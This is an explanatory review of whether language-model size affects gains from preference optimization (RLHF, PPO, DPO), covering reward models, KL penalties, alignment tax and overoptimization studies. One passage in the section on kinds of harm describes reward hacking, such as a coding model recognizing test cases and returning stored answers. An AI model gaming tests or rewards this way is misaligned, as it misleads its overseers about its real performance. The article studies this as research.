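# Does a language model need to be large enough before preference optimization helps it?

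## What preference optimization does, and what it would mean for a model to be too small

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training that follows pretraining. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. Preference optimization then adjusts the network so that people, or a model of people's judgments, score its outputs more highly. The procedure is the same for a network with one billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) as for one a hundred times larger, but it is less clear whether it helps both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that OpenAI's labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. In a later summarization experiment,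 however, a one-billion-parameter model collapsed under the same kind of training.

### From examples to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook of the field, is organized around the classic three-step recipe. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the pretrained network to assign higher probability to example outputs. The result is a policy π(y|x), a distribution over outputs y given a prompt x.

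Next, people compare outputs. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and split every ranking into pairs. A second network, the reward model, learns from the pairs to give each output a single number r(x,y). It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer. The link between the numbers and the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers output y_w to output y_l is

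P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward gap of 1 means people choose the higher-reward output 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training minimizes the loss −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), averaged over the comparisons, where y_w is the output the person chose and y_l is the other one. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to the reward of every output for a prompt does not change the loss.

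The reward model is only a rough estimate of human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons, so there was little room for improvement. More data would not remove every error. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three people each rank three outputs consistently, but their pooled votes form a cycle: two thirds prefer the first output to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. A reward model that gives each output a single score cannot reproduce these preferences. Because reward models make such errors, researchers distinguish the proxy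 reward, which is the score that training maximizes, from a gold reward, which is a better measure of quality that they use only to judge the result.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the last step the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. The algorithm maximizes

E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

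where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own outputs. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model. The KL distance (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) over outputs that the policy produces, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Suppose a policy came to give one fixed output to some prompt, and the reference policy had given that output once in a thousand times. The distance on that prompt would be ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. The KL coefficient β is the price in reward of each nat.

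The penalty exists because the reward model learned from a limited range of outputs, which came mostly from SFT policies in Ouyang and colleagues' work. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) note in *Back to Basics* that the text loses coherence without it. The penalty for an output grows without bound as the output's probability under the reference policy approaches zero. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) say in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this is why the penalty keeps a policy away from text to which the reference model assigns almost no probability. The penalty does less to prevent monotony. It might be hundreds of nats for gibberish, but it is only 6.9 nats for endlessly repeating one passable output in the example above. Some developers leave the penalty out when the reward comes from checking an answer instead of from a learned model. Wang and colleagues list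 the OLMo 3 and Magistral model families as examples.

Three algorithms recur in the experiments on model size. All of them sample outputs from the policy and raise the probability of those that score better than expected. They differ mainly in how they set the expected score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the reward from the partial output, and it clips each update to limit how far the policy moves in one step. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also drops the critic and compares each output's reward with the average for its group, but it divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group and keeps PPO's clipping.

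None of these algorithms can reinforce an output that the policy never samples. They need headroom, meaning better outputs that the starting policy sometimes produces and that training can make frequent. If all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, because all are bad or all are good, the reward provides no training signal for RLOO and GRPO on that prompt.

### The ideal solution, and DPO

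If the policy could be any distribution at all, the best one would be

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x), a sum over all possible outputs, makes the probabilities add up to one. The reason is short. For a single prompt, the quantity that training maximizes equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the policy equals π*.

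*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turned this formula into a training method, DPO, that needs no reinforcement learning. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, but it is the same for two outputs to the same prompt, so it cancels from the gap r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l), which is all that the Bradley–Terry model uses. Putting this gap into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

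−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

DPO can thus train on a fixed set of pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling. But the pairs may not determine how much probability the policy gives to other outputs. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three outputs, in which the reference policy gives the first two a probability of one half each and never gives the third. The only comparison favors the first output over the second. Reinforcement learning on a reward that fits this comparison would put all the probability on the first output. But the DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second output has probability zero, so the policy may move most of its probability to the third, which the data don't cover. What a real policy does with outputs outside the pairs therefore depends on how the network generalizes, and a small network may well generalize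 differently from a large one.

### Where size can enter

The formula for π* has no term for model size, so with the same reference policy, reward and β, the ideal solution is the same for a model with one billion parameters as for one with a hundred billion. Size can matter only through the reference policy, what the network can represent, and side effects of training.

The reference policy matters because the formula multiplies its probabilities. Suppose a prompt has one good kind of output, whose reward is 1 higher than that of everything else, and β is 0.2. The formula then multiplies the odds of a good output by e^5, or about 148. A strong starting model that succeeds one time in ten would end up succeeding 94% of the time, while a weak one that succeeds one time in ten thousand would reach only 1.5%. The weak model's rate would stay low because it rarely produced good outputs to begin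 with, not because its training failed. Halving β would raise the 1.5% to about 69%, but it would amplify the reward model's mistakes in the same way. A weak starting model may therefore need to move further from its reference policy for the same gain, to where the reward is less reliable.

Starting from a good model also seems to make training more stable. Earlier attempts to train text generators with simple reinforcement learning often failed, which Ahmadian and colleagues attribute to random or weak starting points. A pretrained model concentrates probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, which keeps the updates small. In their experiments with Llama and Pythia models, PPO's clipping was active less than 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues report, in a review of work on tasks with checkable answers, that reinforcement learning helps strong base models far more than weak ones,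 while SFT helps both.

Capacity, meaning how much a policy can represent, matters because the derivation of π* allowed any distribution, while training searches only those the network can express. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) explicitly assumes that the ideal policy is among them. When that assumption fails, the method settles on the policy that best fits the preferences, which may not be the one closest to the ideal. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) likewise treats a "strong reward model, weak policy model" as a separate case; when both are strong enough, reinforcement learning and DPO can each recover the optimal policy. Reinforcement learning minimizes KL(π ‖ π*), which penalizes a restricted network heavily for producing outputs that are rare under π* and lightly for omitting some that are common. The network will therefore tend to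 cover fewer of the good outputs instead of spreading over bad ones.

This theory doesn't specify how many parameters a network needs, and the number presumably depends on the reward. Almost any network can make its outputs longer, but making each summary more accurate is harder because the policy must favor different content for every prompt.

Preference optimization can also have side effects, because the updates that improve outputs on the preference data change weights that the network also uses for other tasks, such as translation or arithmetic. A small network might have less room to keep those skills while learning the preferred behavior. The experiments seldom isolate this effect, or separate capacity from the quality of the starting model, because they measure capacity by parameter count. A pretrained network with more parameters can represent more and also starts from a better reference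 policy.

### Four kinds of harm

A claim that preference optimization hurt a model can rest on different measurements. One is the model's score on ordinary tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models scored lower on tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), everyday inference (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation, even though labelers liked the outputs better. They called this loss an alignment tax, and greatly reduced it by mixing in updates on pretraining text. A gain on the same kind of test is an alignment bonus.

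Overoptimization, by contrast, is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. OpenAI researchers charted this pattern across model sizes in a controlled study. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives the two usual explanations. The policy may drift to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, where poor text can get a high score, or the reward model may have learned a spurious preference from the start, such as one for length. A KL penalty limits drift, but it does much less against a bias that already affects outputs close to the reference policy.

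A policy can also collapse into a degenerate mode, a narrow and low-quality pattern such as a fixed template or run-together words. Anyone who reads a few dozen samples will notice the collapse, but an average score alone will not always reveal it. The proxy reward can be high if the reward model scores the template highly, or low if the updates have ruined the policy.

Finally, some exploits look deliberate, as when a coding model writes a program that recognizes the test cases and returns stored answers. Researchers use "reward hacking" for any way of earning proxy reward with outputs that fail the intended task, and some use it interchangeably with overoptimization. But this kind of exploit takes skill. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 avoided learned reward models in its first stages of reinforcement learning because they expected that,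 in large-scale training, the model would learn to exploit the reward models' flaws. The effect of size could well be reversed for these exploits, with larger models more prone to them, since a small policy may lack the skill to cheat just as it lacks the skill to solve the problem.

A model can gain on one of these measures and lose on another. Labelers preferred the outputs of Ouyang and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of a model over 100 times its size, but the smaller model did slightly worse than untuned GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The larger models in the series improved on that test. Such mixed results are unsurprising if, as Lambert describes it, preference training largely changes style and improves capabilities less. A small model may have enough capacity to learn a style people like without becoming more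 reliable.

### When the policy and the reward model grow together

The evidence is hard to interpret mainly because many experiments enlarge the policy and the reward model at the same time. Developers often build both from the same SFT model, as Ahmadian and colleagues point out, so larger policies come with larger reward models, which are usually more accurate. When the smallest policy in such an experiment does badly, the cause may be its own lack of capacity or the poor reward model used to train it. In the second case, a better reward model would fix the problem without enlarging the policy.

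Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, used 6-billion-parameter reward models for all three of their policies, which had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, because larger reward models took more compute and trained unstably. The smallest policy therefore learned from a reward model more than four times its size, and its critic was initialized from that same model. Labelers preferred the outputs of all three policies to those of GPT-3. This is evidence that a small policy can gain from preference optimization when its reward model is not equally small, but not that it would have gained from a reward model of its own size.

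Two policies trained with the same β can also end up at different KL distances from the reference model, because the distance depends on how much the rewards of their outputs vary, how long training lasts and how easily training changes each network. A difference between a small and a large policy at the same β may therefore shrink, or even reverse, when they are compared at the same KL distance.

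## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: small models lost general ability and large ones gained

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, trained chat assistants of seven sizes with the same method, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). After this training, the small models did worse on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, while the two largest did better. The researchers put the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters, but results from other model families do not support a general threshold at that size.

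### One recipe at seven sizes

The models had the same design as a series that Askell, Bai and colleagues introduced in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The models in that series have 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, and each was pretrained on 400 billion tokens of text.

Crowdworkers held text conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. They picked the more helpful response when they were looking for help and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behavior. In the second case, training treated the less harmful response as the better one. The main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Almost all the responses came from models with 52 billion parameters.

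The recipe used context distillation instead of supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers. The researchers placed a long prompt of sample conversations with a helpful assistant in front of ordinary text and recorded which next tokens the plain 52-billion-parameter model predicted. They then trained each of the seven models to make the same predictions without the prompt. PPO started from these distilled models.

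The KL coefficient β was only 0.001, so a policy 100 nats from its reference lost 0.1 in reward. That is equivalent to changing the chance that a person prefers one output over another from 50% to about 52.5%. The penalty did little to constrain policies of any size, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary.

### Lower scores from models that people preferred

The main result is an average score over seven tests: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), Lambada (predicting the last word of a passage), HellaSwag (everyday inference), OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (all school science questions), and TriviaQA (trivia). The models answered the questions both zero-shot, with only the question, and few-shot, with solved examples before each question.

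The smaller models lost zero-shot accuracy relative to plain pretrained models of the same size, a loss that Bai and colleagues call a severe "alignment tax". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters gained zero-shot accuracy on every test except TriviaQA. When prompts included solved examples, these larger models did only about as well as they had before preference training. This suggests that the zero-shot gains came mostly from better interpreting questions given without examples, since solved examples also show what a question asks for.

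The researchers also applied preference training to models that had first been trained on extra Python code, although the preference data contained hardly any programming. On HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions, small models again got worse and large ones got better. The large models improved modestly, and giving the 52-billion-parameter model a prompt with a few coding examples, without preference training, helped slightly more.

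Crowdworkers nevertheless preferred the trained small models to the untrained ones, even though training had made them less accurate. Bai and colleagues note that models over fifty times smaller than the largest, or under about a billion parameters, learned and improved. They measured this with Elo ratings, which turn head-to-head choices into a score. Trained models outscored the distilled models they started from by roughly the same margin at every size.

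The figure of 10 billion parameters is approximate because the series has no model between 2.7 and 13 billion. The change from losing general ability to gaining it could fall anywhere in that range. The coding experiment left out the 2.7-billion-parameter model because it was too unstable, so the gap there runs from 810 million to 13 billion.

### Did the small models forget?

Bai and colleagues attribute the difference between small and large models to larger models fine-tuning more effectively and forgetting less of what they already know. They cite earlier work for both points, and describe aligned behavior as one more skill that a large model can learn alongside its others. But they did not test whether forgetting caused their own small models to lose general ability.

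An earlier result suggests that small models can get worse at a task without forgetting anything. Askell and colleagues trained the same series of models further on Python code, then gave them a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. On HumanEval and QuixBugs, another coding test, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse and the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models noticeably better. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the small models can't have forgotten anything. Askell and colleagues think the prompt confused them. On Lambada, however, the prompt slightly lowered accuracy with no clear trend by size, and the formatting of the test affected accuracy far more than the prompt did.

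Some of the small models' loss in 2022 may have had the same cause. Context distillation trained every model to behave as if such a prompt were present. The comparison with plain pretrained models therefore combines any harm from that step with the harm from reinforcement learning. Distillation probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because small models also lost accuracy in the coding runs, which started from the Python-trained models.

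The tests also favored large models. Bai and colleagues listed the answer options in the multiple-choice questions, which tends to raise large models' scores and lower small models'. They warn that this format can make an ability seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. They also note that reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's outputs, so the trained model may rarely produce any of the valid answers in a rigidly formatted test. A low score may therefore partly reflect an unfamiliar format.

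### The same reward model for every policy

Small policies may also have learned from worse rewards. In one series of experiments, Bai and colleagues trained policies of all seven sizes against a reward model with 52 billion parameters. In a second series, they trained each policy against a reward model of its own size. They split the comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half, so that they could train a policy against one reward model and score it with another.

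In every run, the two reward models gave similar scores early in training, but the second later gave lower scores than the first. This gap is a sign of overoptimization, although two reward models trained on similar data may share some mistakes. Policies trained with small reward models eventually scored poorly with the 52-billion-parameter one. When all the policies were trained with the 52-billion-parameter reward model, small and large ones gained reward at a similar rate as the square root of the KL distance grew. But the small policies were harder to keep stable, and the researchers cut some runs short.

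Anthropic's researchers suspect that the instability arose because the reward model had learned from the outputs of 52-billion-parameter models, and much smaller models write quite differently. If so, the reward model, which was the same for every policy, was less reliable for the small ones because their outputs were further from its training data.

Bai and colleagues mention the same caveat about the test scores. Their description of the training setup does not specify which size of reward model was used to train the policies scored on the seven tests, and they did not compare the loss of general ability under better and worse rewards. The rewards must have been of some use to small policies, since crowdworkers liked the results, but they may also have caused changes that damaged other skills without improving helpfulness.

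### At OpenAI the largest model lost the most

Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research on small models alone could mislead people who naively extrapolate from it. Extrapolating from their large models would have been risky too, because all three of Ouyang and colleagues' policies lost some general ability after plain PPO. For each model size, the table gives zero-shot scores for untuned GPT-3, for GPT-3 after PPO, and for GPT-3 after PPO with pretraining text mixed in.

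| Test | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 54.9 → 50.7 → 55.2 | 67.3 → 64.6 → 69.0 | 78.1 → 74.3 → 80.7 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 52.0 → 45.4 → 45.5 | 58.7 → 47.4 → 47.2 | 64.3 → 43.7 → 59.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 17.7 → 14.7 → 14.7 | 20.0 → 12.3 → 10.6 | 27.5 → 13.1 → 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 30.7 → 19.9 → 25.8 | 35.0 → 25.2 → 30.4 | 38.9 → 24.2 → 34.3 |

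F1 and BLEU measure how closely the model's text overlaps with a correct answer or translation. After plain PPO, the largest model lost the most points on three of the four tests. On SQuAD it scored below the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement between OpenAI's results and Anthropic's. Once a model has learned to write full, friendly answers, they will overlap less with SQuAD's short reference answers, even when the model knows the answer. The largest model also had the highest starting score, so it could lose the most points. But on HellaSwag, which both studies used, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model fell by almost four points while Anthropic's two largest models improved, so size alone can't explain the difference.

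The two recipes differed in several ways. OpenAI fine-tuned on human-written answers before PPO, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every model size, and set β twenty times higher than Anthropic did. Neither group varied these choices one at a time across model sizes, so it is unclear which mattered.

### Mixing in old text and averaging weights

Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into PPO training. At each step, they computed PPO's update and an ordinary next-token-prediction update, multiplied the next-token-prediction update by 27.8, and applied the sum. They used eight pretraining examples for every output the policy produced for PPO. The same multiplier worked reasonably well for all three model sizes.

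As the table shows, HellaSwag scores recovered fully and translation scores recovered partly. Zero-shot SQuAD scores mostly recovered at 175 billion parameters but did not recover at the smaller sizes. When the prompt included solved examples, though, SQuAD scores at all three sizes returned to about GPT-3's level or above. DROP scores improved less.

Strengthening the KL penalty did not work as a substitute for mixing in pretraining text. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times its usual value, the reward dropped significantly and scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not recover. One likely reason is that the penalty compares the policy with its reference only on responses to the training prompts. It therefore does little to protect the many skills that pretraining text covers and those prompts do not.

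Anthropic's recipe did not include this kind of mixing. If it had, the small models might have kept more of their general ability without being any larger.

Another remedy is to average the model's weights from before and after training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) cites *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that averaging reduces the alignment tax. In the 2025 paper's own experiments, however, merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting.

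In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) took models of 8 to 14 billion parameters that had been through supervised fine-tuning and merged them with their earlier versions. The closer the merged weights were to the old ones, the more general ability the model kept and the less it gained on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning had caused the most forgetting, so this trade-off could be milder for preference optimization.

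### The tax in newer models

A small change in average accuracy can hide large losses offset by gains elsewhere. Harmon and colleagues therefore counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, and subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. They compared public base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with their instruction-tuned versions on 12 benchmarks. By this measure, forgetting was low to moderate and decreased as models grew. It was worst on questions about culture and general knowledge. Many answers to mathematics questions went from wrong to right.

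This agrees in direction with Anthropic's result, but developers usually combine supervised and preference training in such models, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Harmon and colleagues also list a contrary finding by Luo and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on a series of tasks and saw forgetting get worse as models got larger.

Thede and colleagues better isolated the effect of preference optimization. They trained seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical data, using DPO, supervised fine-tuning or both. They then measured how scores changed on 28 benchmarks of factual knowledge, reasoning, and habits such as refusing requests and following a format.

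The training method mattered much more than model size. Under matched training conditions, DPO lowered scores by under 3% on average, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by almost 13%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise reports less forgetting with GRPO than with supervised fine-tuning across its tasks and models. Thede and colleagues saw no consistent relationship between size and forgetting. The one clear exception was citing sources correctly, where smaller models lost more.

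DPO helped smaller models more than larger ones on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. It improved Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model by 5.8% and left the 14- and 80-billion-parameter models almost unchanged. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model improved by 15.4%, and its 70-billion-parameter model improved by 4.9%. The smaller models probably had more room to improve.

The alignment tax still appears in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) studies ways to reduce it in two models of these sizes, using comparisons that Anthropic released from the 2022 project. But the two models are too close in size to show a trend with scale.

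None of this repeats Anthropic's experiment exactly. Thede and colleagues started from models that had already been instruction-tuned, so the largest losses may have happened earlier. Their smallest model is also bigger than five of Anthropic's seven. And a recent 4-billion-parameter model was trained on far more text than the 400 billion tokens used to train Anthropic's 2.7-billion-parameter one, and is a much stronger starting point. A developer today could not use the 2022 boundary to decide how many parameters are enough, even if it had been exact.

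## OpenAI's controlled study: policy size, reward-model size and KL varied one at a time

The experiments with assistants at Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't separate the effect of policy size from the effects of the reward model and the KL penalty. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied these three factors one at a time. They found that a larger reward model allowed more useful training before quality began to fall. The larger of the two policies they tested gained less from training than the smaller one and exploited the reward model's errors about as much. But the policies had 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so it remains open whether much smaller ones would have failed.

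### A reward model in place of people

Charting overoptimization requires measuring quality many times during training and detecting small differences, which takes more human judgments than researchers can usually afford. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons, and defined its score as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of policy outputs, always marking the output with the higher gold reward as preferred.

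The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They left out two smaller models that performed close to chance.

The policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human-written answers. Gao and colleagues optimized them against a proxy reward model and scored the outputs with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold rewards to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting average.

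| What changed | Values | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model size | 3 million to 3 billion parameters | 1.2-billion-parameter policy, 90,000 comparisons, no KL penalty |
| Number of comparisons | From below 2,000 upward | 12-million-parameter reward model, no KL penalty |
| Policy size | 1.2 and 6 billion parameters | 12-million-parameter reward model (then a 3-billion-parameter one), no KL penalty |
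| KL coefficient β | Several values | 1.2-billion-parameter policy and reward model |

### Keeping the best of n outputs

Gao and colleagues optimized the policies with two methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy's weights. A larger n means stronger optimization.

In one example from "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", the 1.2-billion-parameter policy answers the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model picked "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a higher proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it picked a description of a pothole, which had a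 gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model makes mistakes too, and results for single questions are much noisier than the averages.

The outputs that best-of-n keeps form a new distribution, with its own KL distance from the policy. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, named after the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, gives this distance as

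KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL distance for best-of-n is about 5.9 nats with 1,000 samples and 10 nats with 60,000. In OpenAI's earlier work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality started to fall. Getting that far with best-of-n takes many samples because the distance grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues reduced the computation by drawing one large pool of outputs per prompt and averaging the result over all possible subsets of size n.

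Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true KL distance. Suppose a policy has only two possible outputs, equally likely, and one is better. The true distance can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when every output is so improbable that n samples rarely include repeats. It gives two policies the same KL distance at the same n, but their true distances may differ if one repeats itself more.

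### The overoptimization laws

Gao and colleagues expressed their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL distance. Bai and colleagues, who had seen reward rise roughly linearly with d, explain why it is a natural unit. A small change to the policy changes the reward in proportion to the size of the change. The KL distance starts at its minimum, zero, so it grows with the square of the change. Reward therefore grows in proportion to d.

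There is also a theoretical limit on how much any policy can gain at a given KL distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) assumes that gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and shows that a policy at KL distance K can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). With σ = 1, a policy at 10 nats could gain at most about 4.5, even with a perfect reward model.

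Real proxies have errors, so the gold reward bends away from a straight line and eventually falls. Gao and colleagues fitted it with

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, and

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n.

Here R is the gold reward, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. A larger a means a faster gain, and a larger b means the gain turns into a loss sooner. The researchers found these forms by trying several rather than deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning law probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

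The peak of the reinforcement learning law follows from setting its slope to zero:

a − b·log d − b = 0, so d* = exp(a/b − 1).

At that point a − b·log d* equals b, so the peak height is b·d*. For best-of-n, the same steps give d* = a/(2b) and a peak height of a²/(4b).

For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.4 for reinforcement learning (illustrative values, not the study's), then d* = exp(1.5), or about 4.48. The gold reward peaks at 0.4 × 4.48 = 1.79, at a KL distance of about 20 nats. If b is 0.5 instead, d* is about 2.72, and the gold reward peaks at 1.36, at about 7.4 nats. Raising b by a quarter therefore reduces the KL distance at the peak by almost two thirds and the peak reward by about a quarter.

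The law also implies a broad peak, whatever the values of a and b. A policy that stops at half the best KL distance gets 95% of the largest possible gain, and one that goes to twice the best distance gets 92%. The gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the best distance. A peak this flat is hard to locate precisely in a noisy run, so small differences in where two policies peak may not mean much.

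### Noise and drift

Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a proxy can mislead. In the simpler one, the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for the noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold reward rises by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

for every unit of proxy reward. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. But this fraction is always positive, so noise of this kind could make the gold reward rise more slowly and could never make it fall.

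The researchers therefore attribute most of the fall in gold reward to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If they are right, b measures how badly the reward model handles unfamiliar outputs. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also attributes the fall to the reward model's overestimates.

### Larger reward models moved the peak

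With the policy held at 1.2 billion parameters, b fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of a fitted all the reward models. The peak is at exp(a/b − 1), so when a is fixed, a smaller b means a later and higher peak. For best-of-n, both a and b changed smoothly with reward-model size.

When each policy is trained against a reward model of its own size, as in one of Anthropic's two series, the smallest policies would therefore overoptimize earliest even if policy size had no effect.

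More preference data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. With more, they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger reward models didn't need much less data to reach the threshold, though Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be specific to their setup.

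The threshold doesn't seem to come from too few training steps. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. Reward models trained for one pass over 2,000 comparisons had an average loss of 0.686 across sizes. Four passes over the same comparisons reduced it only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data, but Aouad and colleagues propose one for the peak gold reward. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them, and applied best-of-n to outputs from a fixed policy. The peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats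 of KL distance. Their results fitted a smooth curve from 600 comparisons upward, so the threshold near 2,000 may not apply to newer pretrained models.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of size. They found weak evidence for this, but *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports cases in which the more accurate reward model produced the worse policy.

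### The larger policy gained less and overoptimized equally

To test policy size, Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, using both PPO and best-of-n. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and improved less before its peak. The difference was clearest with best-of-n. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) later also found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that larger policies tended to benefit less from a fixed reward model.

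The gold rewards of both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner because it might find the reward model's weaknesses more efficiently. The gap between the proxy and gold rewards, which indicates how much of the apparent gain comes from exploiting the proxy, was also almost the same for both. After the same number of PPO steps, the larger policy had a lower KL distance from its starting point.

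OpenAI's researchers got a similar result when they repeated the comparison with PPO and a 3-billion-parameter reward model. That reward model is 250 times larger than the first one, so the result doesn't depend on using one weak proxy. It does depend on the training method, since Rafailov and colleagues found that with DPO-type training, a one-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately and larger models overoptimized less.

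Gao and colleagues offer a Bayesian explanation for the similarity. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior belief by the strength of the evidence, then rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the ideal policy π* has the same form, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A larger policy may have a better prior because it has learned to more accurately imitate the people who wrote the example answers. The reward model gives both policies the same evidence, flaws included, so it may shift them in much the same way.

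Gao and colleagues didn't test this hypothesis separately. The best-of-n results fit it well, because best-of-n doesn't train the policy, so the policy's size can affect the result only through the outputs it already produces. PPO does change the weights, and the two policies still peaked at similar distances, which suggests that 1.2 billion parameters were enough to learn what this reward model scored highly.

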